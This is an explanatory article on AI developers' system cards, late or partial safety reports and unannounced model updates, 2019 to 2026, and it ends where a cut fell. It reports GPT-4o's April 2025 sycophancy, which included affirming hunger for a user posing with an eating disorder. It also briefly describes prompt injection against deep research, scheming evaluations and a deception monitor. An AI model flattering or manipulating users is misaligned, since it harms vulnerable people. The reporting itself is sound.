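# AI models released before their documentation: missing, late and partial system cards and release notes

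## What developers publish with a model, and what they promised, 2019 to 2024

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models, the trained programs behind products such as ChatGPT, usually publish some account of what each new model can do, how they tested it, where it fails and what safeguards they added. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Google have both announced models months before publishing safety results for them, and developers also change models already in use without explaining the change. For most of the period since 2019, companies decided when to publish. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, observed in comments on a draft California policy report that most transparency in the field came from voluntary commitments (CDT, 2025). Laws with publication deadlines came only in 2025 and 2026.

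A *model card* describes a single model's intended uses, test results and known limits. A *system card* is longer and also covers the model's safeguards and the product around it, usually with tests for dangerous capabilities such as helping people make weapons or break into computers. A *technical report* explains how a developer built a model or model family and how it performs, and sometimes includes a safety section. *Release notes* are short, dated entries on what changed in a product or model, and they matter most to people who already use it. An *addendum* is a short supplement that extends an earlier system card to a new version or variant. "Safety report" is a convenient name for any of these documents that includes safety test results.

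### The model card and its readers

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed the model card. Most of its nine authors worked at Google. They were troubled that people discovered faults in commercial systems only after companies had put the systems to use. They gave the example of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, who found that commercial face recognition failed to detect her face. She and other researchers then showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Machine learning had no equivalent of the datasheets that makers of electronic components publish on how each part performs under different test conditions.

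Mitchell and colleagues proposed that every released model come with a model card, a record of one to two pages in nine sections. "Model details" gives the developer, date, version, type and licence. "Intended use" lists the tasks and users the developer had in mind, and the uses to avoid. "Factors" lists the groups of people, instruments and conditions across which performance may vary, and "metrics" explains the choice of performance measures. Two sections describe the evaluation data and the training data. "Quantitative analyses" gives results for each factor separately and for combinations of factors, such as age and gender. The last two sections are "ethical considerations" and "caveats and recommendations".

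The version entry was meant to let readers match a known bug to the right version of the model. Mitchell and colleagues did not require developers to reveal proprietary training techniques. Developers who could not describe the training data in full could give minimal details, such as how the data divides among the relevant groups.

A model card describes a model in isolation, but most people use a model through a chat product with filters, search tools and instructions that the company wrote. In *Blueprints of Trust*, a paper from the software company Red Hat, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) compare the bare model to an engine without a car. They credit Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, with formalising the system card in response. Meta's 22 cards explain to ordinary users how the systems behind feeds and search rank what they see. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the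 Claude models, use "system card" to mean a long report on safety tests, red-teaming (attempts by testers to make a model misbehave) and dangerous capabilities. Google prefers model cards, and Microsoft publishes "Transparency Notes", which serve much the same purpose as system cards. Sidhpurwala and colleagues warn that the lack of a standard structure makes it hard for buyers to compare products.

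Business customers have perhaps the most practical use for these documents. According to Sidhpurwala and colleagues, a firm that adopts an AI system reads the prohibited uses to see where it might incur liability, the test results to decide where a human must check the output, and the known limitations to choose extra guardrails. Its procurement and legal staff want to know where the training data came from. Outside researchers need disclosure to study risks and impacts, and CDT adds that it makes companies easier to hold accountable when their systems cause harm. Mitchell and colleagues expected regulators to use model cards to decide what to ask developers, and expected people affected by a model to use them in seeking remedies. The hope of helping affected people looks the weakest, because *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) repeats a concern that such documentation suits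 practitioners and regulators better than the people a model affects.

For all of these readers, the publication date matters as well as the content. A company that picks a model in launch week can't take into account a safety report published three months later.

### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described both the model's strengths and its faults. GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored around the bottom 10%. But it still made up facts ("hallucinated"), could take in only a limited amount of text at once and did not learn from experience. A system card after the appendix covered risks such as bias, disinformation, loss of privacy and cyberattacks, and described what OpenAI had done about them, including adversarial testing with domain experts.

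OpenAI disclosed very little about how it had built GPT-4. The "GPT-4 Technical Report" identifies the model as a Transformer, the standard design for language models, which OpenAI trained on public and licensed data and then tuned with human feedback. It leaves out the model's size, the hardware, the computing power used in training, the make-up of the data and the training method. One chart shows how closely OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's performance from much smaller models, but OpenAI scaled the axis for computing power so that GPT-4 equals 1, which hides the actual figure.

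In a single sentence, OpenAI attributed the omissions to the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models. It did not say which reason applied to which omission. Most of the omissions were arguably within the spirit of the model card, since the 2019 proposal by Mitchell and colleagues excused developers from revealing proprietary techniques. But the proposal also asked for at least a rough breakdown of the training data, and OpenAI named only two broad sources. OpenAI said it planned to share more technical detail with outside parties, who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

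*From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's models, credits the report with setting a precedent for later GPT releases and the industry by presenting benchmark comparisons, safety disclosures and plain statements of limitations together. OpenAI also continued to disclose little about training data. The *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), for a successor model, lists the main ingredients as web pages, code and mathematics, and images, audio and video. It names one data partner, the image library Shutterstock, and gives no amounts.

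### Three voluntary pledges

In July 2023, four months after GPT-4's release, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) accepted eight voluntary commitments at the White House. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. Under the sixth commitment in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies promise to publish a report for each significant new public model release within the commitments' scope. The report should include the safety evaluations, limitations that affect the model's appropriate uses, its effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial tests of its fitness for deployment.

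The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, followed with the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, which is dated 30 October 2023 in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. Under action 3 of the code, developers should publish "transparency reports" on all new significant releases of advanced AI systems. The suggested contents resemble the White House list, with risks to human rights added. California's law SB 53 later gave the phrase "transparency reports" its own legal meaning.

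The third pledge came out of an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK government published *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 21 May and added more signatories to the original 16 in February 2025. Most of the text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, concerns safety frameworks, which are companies' published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what safeguards each level requires. One clause, in a list of "current best practices", covers reporting on individual models. In it, the companies affirm that they will publicly report capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses. Unlike the White House text, the clause does not list required test results.

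The July 2023 commitments applied only to models more powerful overall than the industry frontier, and named GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Amazon's Titan as reference points. A model that merely equalled GPT-4 therefore needed no report, and a company that trailed its rivals might never owe one. For the September round, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) instead covered models more powerful than the signing company's own most advanced model, so trailing companies now had something to report. A cheaper or smaller model that did not beat its maker's best was still exempt, however many people used it. Neither text makes clear whether the first seven signers moved to the September wording.

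The G7 code applies to "the most advanced AI systems" but gives no criteria for identifying them. The Seoul text applies to general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. The documents that refer to "significant" releases do not define the term, and none of the documents deals with models that a company opens to the public under a label such as "preview" or "experimental". Outsiders have had to judge for themselves which models the pledges cover, as Nolan and Kahn (2025) did in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* when they applied all three pledges to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

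No pledge sets a deadline for publishing a model's report. The preamble to the July 2023 commitments comes closest. In it, the White House described a duty to make sure products are safe before companies introduce them to the public, and included publishing the test results in that duty. But the preamble is the administration's own statement of principle, and it does not appear in the September document. The G7 code has a line about keeping reports up to date, which applies only after the first report is published. The Seoul text sets a deadline only for the safety frameworks, which were due by the next summit, in France.

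All three texts place testing before release. The White House and G7 reports should include the results of tests of whether a model was ready for release, and the Seoul signatories promised to assess risks before deployment. But the companies did not specifically commit to publishing the results by the release date. Read literally, the pledges to publish would still be met by a developer that published six months late. Critics have often read them as requiring publication by release, which is a natural inference since the testing has to be done by then.

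**What a company may withhold.** Under the White House text, companies publish dangerous-capability evaluations only as far as is "responsible". The Seoul text has a wider exception. Companies promise to be transparent about how they assess risks, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still share more detail with trusted actors, such as their home governments. In the G7 code, the listed report contents are only examples, and reporting should respect intellectual property. Under all three texts, the company decides what to withhold. None of them requires the details that OpenAI withheld about GPT-4, so a developer could omit model size, computing power and the make-up of the training data and still keep every promise.

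The White House created no mechanism to monitor compliance with the voluntary commitments, and *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found their wording often vague. To score the 16 signatories, Wang and colleagues had to write their own 30 yes-or-no indicators, using phrases from the text. Seven of the indicators concern public reporting and none concerns timing, because the text contained nothing about timing that they could score. The average company met 53% of the indicators. That figure may understate what some companies did, because it counts only what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. This limitation doesn't apply to public reporting, since the commitment there was to disclose.

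The G7 governments promised to work on monitoring tools. A reporting framework for the Hiroshima code opened in February 2025 under the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. By 4 May 2026, 25 organisations had published reports through it, according to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*. Participation is voluntary, and the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* has organisations themselves attest that their information is accurate to the best of their knowledge.

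The White House commitments did not settle which version of a model outside experts would get to test, a gap that attracted less notice at first. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, raised the question. The experts might test the version about to be released, or an earlier one that would change further in training. GovAI also doubted how much force the commitments would have without legislation.

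### Late reports, and a report on an earlier version

*Documentation lag* is the number of days between a model's first public availability and the publication of its safety report. Both dates are clear for GPT-4o. *Hello GPT‑4o* (OpenAI, 2024) announced the model on 13 May 2024, and OpenAI began rolling out its text and image functions to free and paying ChatGPT users that day. Outside developers could also use it immediately through the API, the interface that lets other software call a model; the programmer Simon Willison tried it there the same day (Willison, 2024). The system card is dated 8 August 2024, so the lag was 87 days.

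OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4o included a scorecard, dated 8 May, under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI rated the model Medium for persuasion and Low for cybersecurity, for acting autonomously, and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It also reported that more than 70 outside experts had tested the model, and promised a "forthcoming system card".

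The card confirmed all four ratings, which the public had had to take on trust for 87 days. Its main contribution was the evidence behind them, which was reassuring. Medium was the highest rating at which OpenAI allowed itself to deploy a model, so readers in May had good reason to ask how close GPT-4o had come to High on persuasion. The August card showed that it had barely passed Low. Articles and chatbots produced with the model were no more persuasive overall than professional human writing, though they did better in three of twelve comparisons. The Low rating for cybersecurity was based on 172 hacking exercises. Given ten attempts at each, the model solved 19% of those at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level.

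The delay is partly defensible, because a complete card could not have existed on 13 May. The card deals mainly with GPT-4o's voice functions, which were not part of the May launch, and external red-teamers kept working through late June. But OpenAI also describes a final round of Preparedness tests before launch, and most of those tests concerned text, which was released first. It could presumably have published the text results in May and the voice results later.

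Other tests in the card were run only after the text version of GPT-4o was already in use. These were done by METR and Apollo Research, two independent organisations that evaluate AI models. METR ran the model on 77 multi-step tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general research. Apollo looked for the abilities a model would need to scheme against its developers, and judged that GPT-4o was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming. The day after the card came out, Stein-Perlman (2024) greeted it with "At last" in *GPT-4o System Card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and noted that the outside evaluations were post-deployment. The lag therefore involved both results that OpenAI had in May but did not publish and tests that nobody had yet run.

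OpenAI presented the GPT-4o system card as consistent with its commitments to the White House. It is unclear whether those commitments covered GPT-4o, which by OpenAI's account matched GPT-4 Turbo on English text and code and surpassed it mainly in other languages, vision and audio. OpenAI nonetheless treated the pledge as applicable and as met by a card published 87 days after the model's release, and nothing in the text of the pledge contradicts that.

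Google similarly announced Gemini 1.5 in February 2024 and published dangerous-capability results for it in June. Those results came at most about four months after the model became publicly available, since the announcement came first.

A system card published on the day of a model's release may not describe the exact model people are using. On 5 December 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and published a system card the same day. OpenAI (2024) had already used the title *OpenAI o1 System Card* in September, when it released o1-preview, an early version, and the smaller o1-mini. In the December card, OpenAI (2024) stated that the evaluations "pertain to the full family of o1 models" and that exact figures for the model in production might vary slightly.

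Readers soon noticed that o1 did worse than o1-preview on some of the tests. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* collects an explanation from public posts by Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee. Roon wrote that some of the benchmarks "were not run on the release version of o1". The Preparedness evaluations in particular had used an earlier checkpoint (a version saved partway through development) that followed instructions less well. Roon said this happened because rapid progress meant the company had to write more of these cards. Roon also argued that the tests exist to certify that a model is not dangerous, not to measure how capable it is.

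An employee's posts are weaker evidence than a company statement, and they do not identify every test that used the older version. However, one passage in the card supports them. OpenAI used a monitor to check about 100,000 responses for signs of deception and reported that it flagged 0.17% of "o1's responses", but a few lines earlier the card states that o1-preview wrote them.

Mowshowitz thought the problem was most serious for the dangerous-capability tests. OpenAI described their results as a lower bound on the risk, because better prompting or further training might reveal more capability. If the released o1 was also more capable than the version OpenAI tested, the true risk could be even further above the published level. Roon's point about certification does not address this, because a certificate for a weaker checkpoint does not cover a stronger one. Mowshowitz considered it plausible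 that a proper test would have moved o1 from Low to Medium in more categories, but thought a High rating unlikely and did not claim that the model was dangerous. OpenAI may have repeated the tests on the final version without publishing the results. On 11 December, Mowshowitz asked the company which parts of the card applied to the released o1 or to its stronger variant, o1 pro, and had received no substantive answer two days later.

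## Unexplained changes to models already in use, 2023 to 2026

A system card can go out of date within a week because companies keep changing models after release. Four days after publishing the GPT-4o system card in August 2024, OpenAI disclosed in its *Model Release Notes* that it had updated the GPT-4o in ChatGPT without changing the model's name.

### How a model changes under the same name

Developers who call a model through an API can often choose between a *snapshot*, which is a fixed, dated version, and an *alias*, which is a name that the AI company can point at a newer version at any time. In March 2025, for example, OpenAI put an improved GPT-4o behind the alias "chatgpt-4o-latest" and planned to bring the improvements to a dated model some weeks later. Apps that used the alias began to behave differently even though their developers had changed nothing. People who use ChatGPT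 pick a model by name, not version, so in effect they are always using an alias.

The most thorough kind of change is new post-training, the stage that turns a raw "base" model into an assistant. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first trains the base model on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, scoring the model's answers on several measures and adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI released five major updates of this kind to GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT, often combining many small adjustments that staff had tested separately. Users who aren't told about such an update may find that the model has a new tone, that it refuses different questions, or that a carefully tuned prompt no longer works.

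A company can also edit the system prompt, the standing instructions it places before every conversation. This takes very little time and doesn't change the model itself. OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational this way in January 2026, and announced the change. Without an announcement, users who notice a different style of answer can't easily tell whether the company's instructions or their own wording caused it.

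Models that reason before they answer also have a setting for how much they think. Less thinking makes answers faster and cheaper, but usually somewhat worse on hard problems. A change to this setting is probably the hardest for a user to notice, because the answer still looks finished.

Outside researchers are also affected, because a result obtained through an alias may describe a model that no longer exists. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

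### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known measurement of such changes dates from the summer of 2023, when many users believed GPT-4 had got worse. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They asked each version the same questions through the API, with the default system prompt and a low-randomness setting. The table gives most of the GPT-4 results from the revised version of the paper.

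| Task | Measure | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? (1,000 numbers) | Correct | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting "happy numbers" in an interval (500 questions) | Correct | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Sensitive questions (100) | Answered directly | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Opinion survey (1,506 questions) | Answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Easy programming problems (50) | Code ran as delivered and passed | 52.0% | 10.0% |
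| Questions needing several searches | Exact match | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| US medical licensing exam | Correct | 86.6% | 82.4% |

Scores on an eighth task, visual puzzles, rose by about two points. GPT-3.5 often changed in the opposite direction from GPT-4. On prime numbers, for instance, its score rose from 49.6% to 76.2% while GPT-4's fell.

Average scores understated how much the models' answers changed. GPT-4's score on the medical exam fell by about four points, but 12.2% of its answers were different in June. Chen and colleagues also ran the same versions of GPT-3.5 twice to check how much of the change was due to chance. GPT-3.5 gave a different opinion on 27% of the survey questions in June, whereas the repeat runs disagreed on 2.8% for the March version and 7.0% for the June version.

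Newspapers asked whether ChatGPT was getting dumber. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the study behind these reports had measured behaviour, not capability. A model acquires its capabilities in the long first stage of training, which companies don't repeat for an update. The cheaper tuning afterwards affects which capabilities a given prompt brings out. A model can therefore fail a question after an update but still be able to answer it if it is worded differently.

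Narayanan and Kapoor had two complaints about the July draft. It tested whether code ran, but not whether the code was correct once someone removed the extra text around it. And all 500 of its arithmetic questions used prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. They tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and concluded that, instead of really doing the arithmetic, the March GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite".

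The revised paper addresses both complaints. The new coding test supports the critics. The June version of GPT-4 had started wrapping its programs in formatting marks, which stopped them from running. After Chen and colleagues removed the marks, its success rate was 70%, compared with 52% for the March version, so its programming had improved.

The prime-number result is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers, and the March version still scored 84.0%. Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, who had deliberately excluded numbers with small factors, they drew these from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000. About two-thirds of those end in an even digit or a 5, and a model that answered "prime" to everything except those cases would also score about 84%. The March score is therefore compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the model was mostly guessing, but it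 doesn't prove it.

Happy numbers are better evidence of a loss that users would notice. A number is happy if repeatedly summing the squares of its digits ends at 1. In March GPT-4 wrote out long working, as the prompt asked, and usually got the count right. In June it skipped the working and gave only an answer, averaging ten characters. It may well have kept the ability, but the same prompt no longer brought it out. In slides from October 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) similarly said that there was no evidence of lost capability, but that slightly different prompts were needed to elicit it. James Zou, who co-wrote the study, told Scientific American (*Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*) that it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

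The distinction matters a lot for judging whether OpenAI had made a worse model, but much less to someone whose software had just broken. A program that ran GPT-4's code unedited would have worked about half the time in March and a tenth of the time in June, because of a few punctuation marks. By contrast, the June version scored far better on the multi-search task, where the March version had ignored the answer format that the surrounding software expected. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that behaviour changes like these make it hard to build reliable products. Snapshots helped only temporarily, since at the time OpenAI kept them for a few months and then required developers to switch to newer versions. Simon Willison doubted that GPT-4 had declined at all, but suggested in a comment he reposted on his blog that "the lack of release notes and transparency may be the biggest story here" (Willison,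 2023).

### "Bug fixes and performance improvements"

By the summer of 2024 OpenAI was publishing notes on model updates, though some contained very little. The entry of 12 August 2024 opened with "Bug fixes and performance improvements", in quotation marks, as a joke about the empty notes that accompany phone apps. OpenAI said that ChatGPT users tended to prefer the new GPT-4o and that it was not a new frontier-class model. It said it would like to explain exactly how the responses differed, but that how to measure and communicate such improvements was "an ongoing area of research in itself".

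A company that retrains a model on better data may not know every way the model's manner has changed. But OpenAI could have published its experiment results showing that users preferred the update. It could also have run a fixed set of questions through the old and new versions and published the differences, as three outside academics had done a year earlier. Such a comparison would have been incomplete but still useful to software developers.

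OpenAI's entry of 5 November 2024 for GPT-4o mini is a single sentence that lists which users received the update but doesn't describe the change. On 20 November OpenAI gave slightly more detail about GPT-4o, mentioning more natural writing and better handling of uploaded files. The entries became fuller in 2025. In January OpenAI reported that GPT-4o's training data now ran to June 2024 instead of November 2023, and told users to expect more emoji.

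OpenAI does not normally write safety reports for updates like these. In 2025 it said that it describes its safety testing in system cards for "big new launches", so a retrained GPT-4o is not covered unless the company chooses to issue an addendum.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out another GPT-4o update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. In its note of 25 April, OpenAI wrote that it had improved the way the model saved memories and solved problems in science and mathematics. It also said it had made "subtle changes to the way it responds", so that the model was more proactive and better at guiding conversations towards productive outcomes. OpenAI did not mention that it had begun rewarding the model in training for answers that drew a thumbs-up from users, a change that later turned out to be important.

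People noticed within days that ChatGPT had become excessively flattering. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a user complained that it called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine, and asked when users would be told how the model changed from day to day. Some of the agreement was dangerous. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a test reported by Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations in praise of hunger, which ChatGPT provided. OpenAI later said that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

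Late on Sunday 27 April, the company edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took around 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of two post-mortems, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. Willison (2025) found it "relatively thin", though he thought it notable that OpenAI had published anything. The second, on 2 May, was much more detailed, and Willison (2025) compared it to a good engineering report on a service outage.

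In that second account, OpenAI described an update that had passed nearly every check. It did well on the company's standard test questions, and users seemed to like it in A/B tests, which give a new version to a small share of users and compare their reactions. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and no pre-launch test measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their concerns against the good test results and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

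The A/B test was a particularly weak safeguard because it relied on signs of user approval, including the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals that had just been added to training. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would probably do well on it. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new reward, together with other changes, had weakened the main signal holding sycophancy in check.

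In a better release note, OpenAI could have told users about the new reward signal and the testers' doubts, which would have given people some idea why the chatbot was suddenly adoring. It would not have warned them about the fault itself, which it had failed to recognise. OpenAI accepted part of this criticism. It admitted that it had put too little in its release notes, and that it had not announced the update proactively, because it expected the change to be fairly subtle.

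OpenAI then promised to announce updates to the models in ChatGPT "whether 'subtle' or not", and to explain known limitations in each announcement. A list of lessons at the end of the same post makes a weaker promise, that OpenAI will "try to communicate" subtle changes that could meaningfully affect how people use ChatGPT. That wording lets the company decide which changes are meaningful, a judgment it had gotten wrong in April.

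### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

The table covers the main notes on changes to existing OpenAI models after 2 May 2025. The October 2026 entry comes from Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, an aggregator that copies OpenAI's notes.

| Date of note | What changed | What OpenAI disclosed | Limitations explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May 2025 | GPT-4o's system instructions | More reliable use of the image tool | None |
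| 6 June 2025 | o4-mini | Withdrawal of an update | None |
| 7 June 2025 | ChatGPT's voice mode | More natural speech, better translation | Occasional poorer audio and stray sounds |
| 3 October 2025 | GPT-5 Instant | Better recognition of distress | None |
| 22 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant's system prompt | More conversational personality | None |
| 4 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Thinking's thinking time | Cuts since 10 January, one of them unintended | None |
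| 10 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured tone, clearer advice | None |
| 16 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasing phrases at the end of answers | None |
| 28 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | More readable answers, loss of the "canvas" editor | None |
| 29 October 2026 | GPT-6 in ChatGPT | Shorter, less flattering answers | None |

OpenAI has announced more small changes than it did in 2024, including edits to system prompts. The October 2026 note also specifies who is affected: free users, subscribers to the cheap Go plan, people who have not signed in, and paying users only after they reach their GPT-6 message limits. OpenAI has done much less to keep its promise about limitations. It explained known faults in the June 2025 voice update but described later updates almost entirely as improvements.

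A list of announcements omits any update that OpenAI didn't announce, and an o4-mini snapshot may have been one. On 6 June 2025, five weeks after the promise, OpenAI wrote in its model notes that it was withdrawing the snapshot, which it had deployed less than a week before. The snapshot was meant to improve response length, but automated monitoring had detected an increase in "content flags". OpenAI didn't explain what kind of content was flagged, or how much. The model notes contain no earlier entry for the snapshot, so their readers learned of it only when OpenAI withdrew it. OpenAI also keeps a changelog, *ChatGPT — Release Notes*, and may have given notice there or elsewhere. If it didn't, it plainly broke the promise, at least for any ChatGPT users who received the snapshot.

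The thinking-time note of 4 February 2026 is a clearer case of late disclosure. On 10 January OpenAI had reduced thinking time on the Standard and Light settings of GPT-5.2 Thinking because, it said, users preferred faster responses. The same update also accidentally reduced it on the Extended setting. OpenAI made another small cut to Standard on 3 February and restored Extended the next day. The model notes for 22 and 29 January contain nothing about thinking time.

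For 25 days, people who had chosen Extended for more careful reasoning got less of it than before. OpenAI gave no figures for any of the cuts, so users could not judge which of their January answers to check again. It also described such changes as routine, saying that it "periodically" adjusts default thinking times based on experiments. The post-mortem was about changes that affect how people use ChatGPT, and a reasoning model's thinking time surely does. OpenAI would therefore be reading its 2025 promise narrowly if it argued that the promise didn't apply because a setting is not an update to a model.

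Another weakness of the release notes as a record is that OpenAI can revise them. The entry dated 29 April 2025, on the withdrawal of the sycophantic GPT-4o, directs readers to the post-mortem of 2 May, so OpenAI must have edited the entry after 29 April. The edit was helpful, but the page does not mark it.

### Anthropic's degraded responses

A model's answers can also get worse when nobody has decided to change anything. Users began to complain about Claude in early August 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on 17 September, traced the problem to three faults in the systems that run the models.

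From 5 August, one fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server, and their next message was then likely to go there too.

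Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. In the third, a shortcut for finding the most likely next words sometimes dropped the most likely one. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding this bug. Anthropic's engineers removed the workaround in late August because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem.

A snapshot does not protect against faults like these, because it keeps the model unchanged but not the systems that run it. Anthropic also warned that its repair, a corrected method of choosing words, might produce slightly different output and that in rare cases users might need to readjust a setting.

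OpenAI knew in April 2025 that it was changing GPT-4o and could have explained the change at the time, whereas Anthropic could not announce bugs it had not found. It is still fair to criticise Anthropic's interim notices. On 9 September Willison (2025) quoted a status message in which Anthropic said the Sonnet 4 bug had affected "a small percentage" of requests between 5 August and 4 September, with more impact from 29 August. Anthropic also said the incident was resolved. The average over the month may have been small, but users learned of the 16% peak only eight days later, when Anthropic was still installing the fix on Amazon's cloud service. On 12 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) had added an older model, Claude Opus 3, to the list of affected models.

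Both companies' tests failed to detect problems that their users noticed. Anthropic said its evaluations didn't detect the damage because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that privacy controls had limited engineers' access to the conversations that went wrong. It promised more sensitive tests and continuous checks on the systems that serve the public. It also denied that it ever lowers model quality because of demand, time of day or server load, as many users had suspected. Outsiders can't check this directly, though Anthropic's detailed account of the bugs makes it more believable.

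Complaints returned in the spring of 2026, this time about Claude Code. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, dated 23 April, Anthropic again identified three causes, two of them deliberate changes. One of these changes, made on 16 April, added a line to the system prompt limiting the length of answers. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm, but a wider set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April. The third cause was a bug that made Claude repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Willison (2026) noted that the complaints had been "grounded in real problems", although the models themselves were not to blame.

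The other deliberate change closely resembles OpenAI's cut in thinking time two months earlier. On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long delays made the program appear frozen. Unlike OpenAI, it explained the change to users at the time, in a dialog box in the product, and they could switch back. Most kept the new default, but many complained that Claude seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. Before the change, its own tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort. But Anthropic wrote in the same post that "we never intentionally degrade our models", which is true only if a model's default settings don't count as part of the model.

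## Launches without safety reports, February to August 2025

Between February and August 2025, OpenAI, Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, each released an important new model to the public without a safety report, and Meta published a report that critics found too thin. The table gives the documentation lag for each document.

| Model | Public launch | Safety report at launch | What came later | Lag |
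|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research (OpenAI) | About 3 February | None | System card, 25 February | 22 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March | None | Short model card, 16 April | 22 days |
| | | | Dangerous-capability results, 28 April | 34 days |
| | | | Technical report, by 26 June | At most 93 days |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | Early April | Short model card, out by 9 April | – | A few days at most |
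| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April | None | Some test scores on a website, 14 May; no system card | 30 days to the scores |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July | None | Model card, 20 August | 42 days |

### Deep research

Deep research is a ChatGPT feature that carries out long investigations on the internet. It runs on an early version of OpenAI's o3 model, tuned for web browsing. OpenAI first offered it to Pro subscribers. TIME counted 22 days from that launch to the safety report, which would put the launch on 3 February.

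OpenAI's explanation was that it had tested the model in stages. Its *Deep Research System Card* (2025) says the company did "rigorous safety testing" and held internal reviews before it opened the tool to Pro users, then ran more human and automated tests before offering it more widely. Some details in the card make this believable. OpenAI describes a final sweep of dangerous-capability tests before launch, and it needed a risk rating by launch day because it could not deploy a model rated above Medium.

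Deep research is the best of the five cases for the defence that a company had done its testing and simply hadn't written it up. But the results would have been useful to early users, such as a firm deciding in early February whether to let staff use the tool near confidential files. Deep research is exposed to prompt injection, in which a web page written by a stranger contains instructions that the model mistakes for its user's. In one test with images, the attack worked 5 times in 27 before OpenAI added protections and once in 38 afterwards. Text attacks almost never worked on the protected version, but OpenAI expected some real attacks to be more advanced than those in its test set.

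The card also records that deep research was the first OpenAI model to receive a Medium rating for cybersecurity. One outside tester used it to find the social media channels of a group with a history of promoting violence.

A three-week delay wasn't inevitable, even though long reports take time to write. OpenAI published system cards on launch day for o1 in December 2024 and for o3 and o4-mini in April 2025. However, the o1 card partly described an earlier version of the model, which was a drawback of publishing quickly.

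### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the "experimental" label

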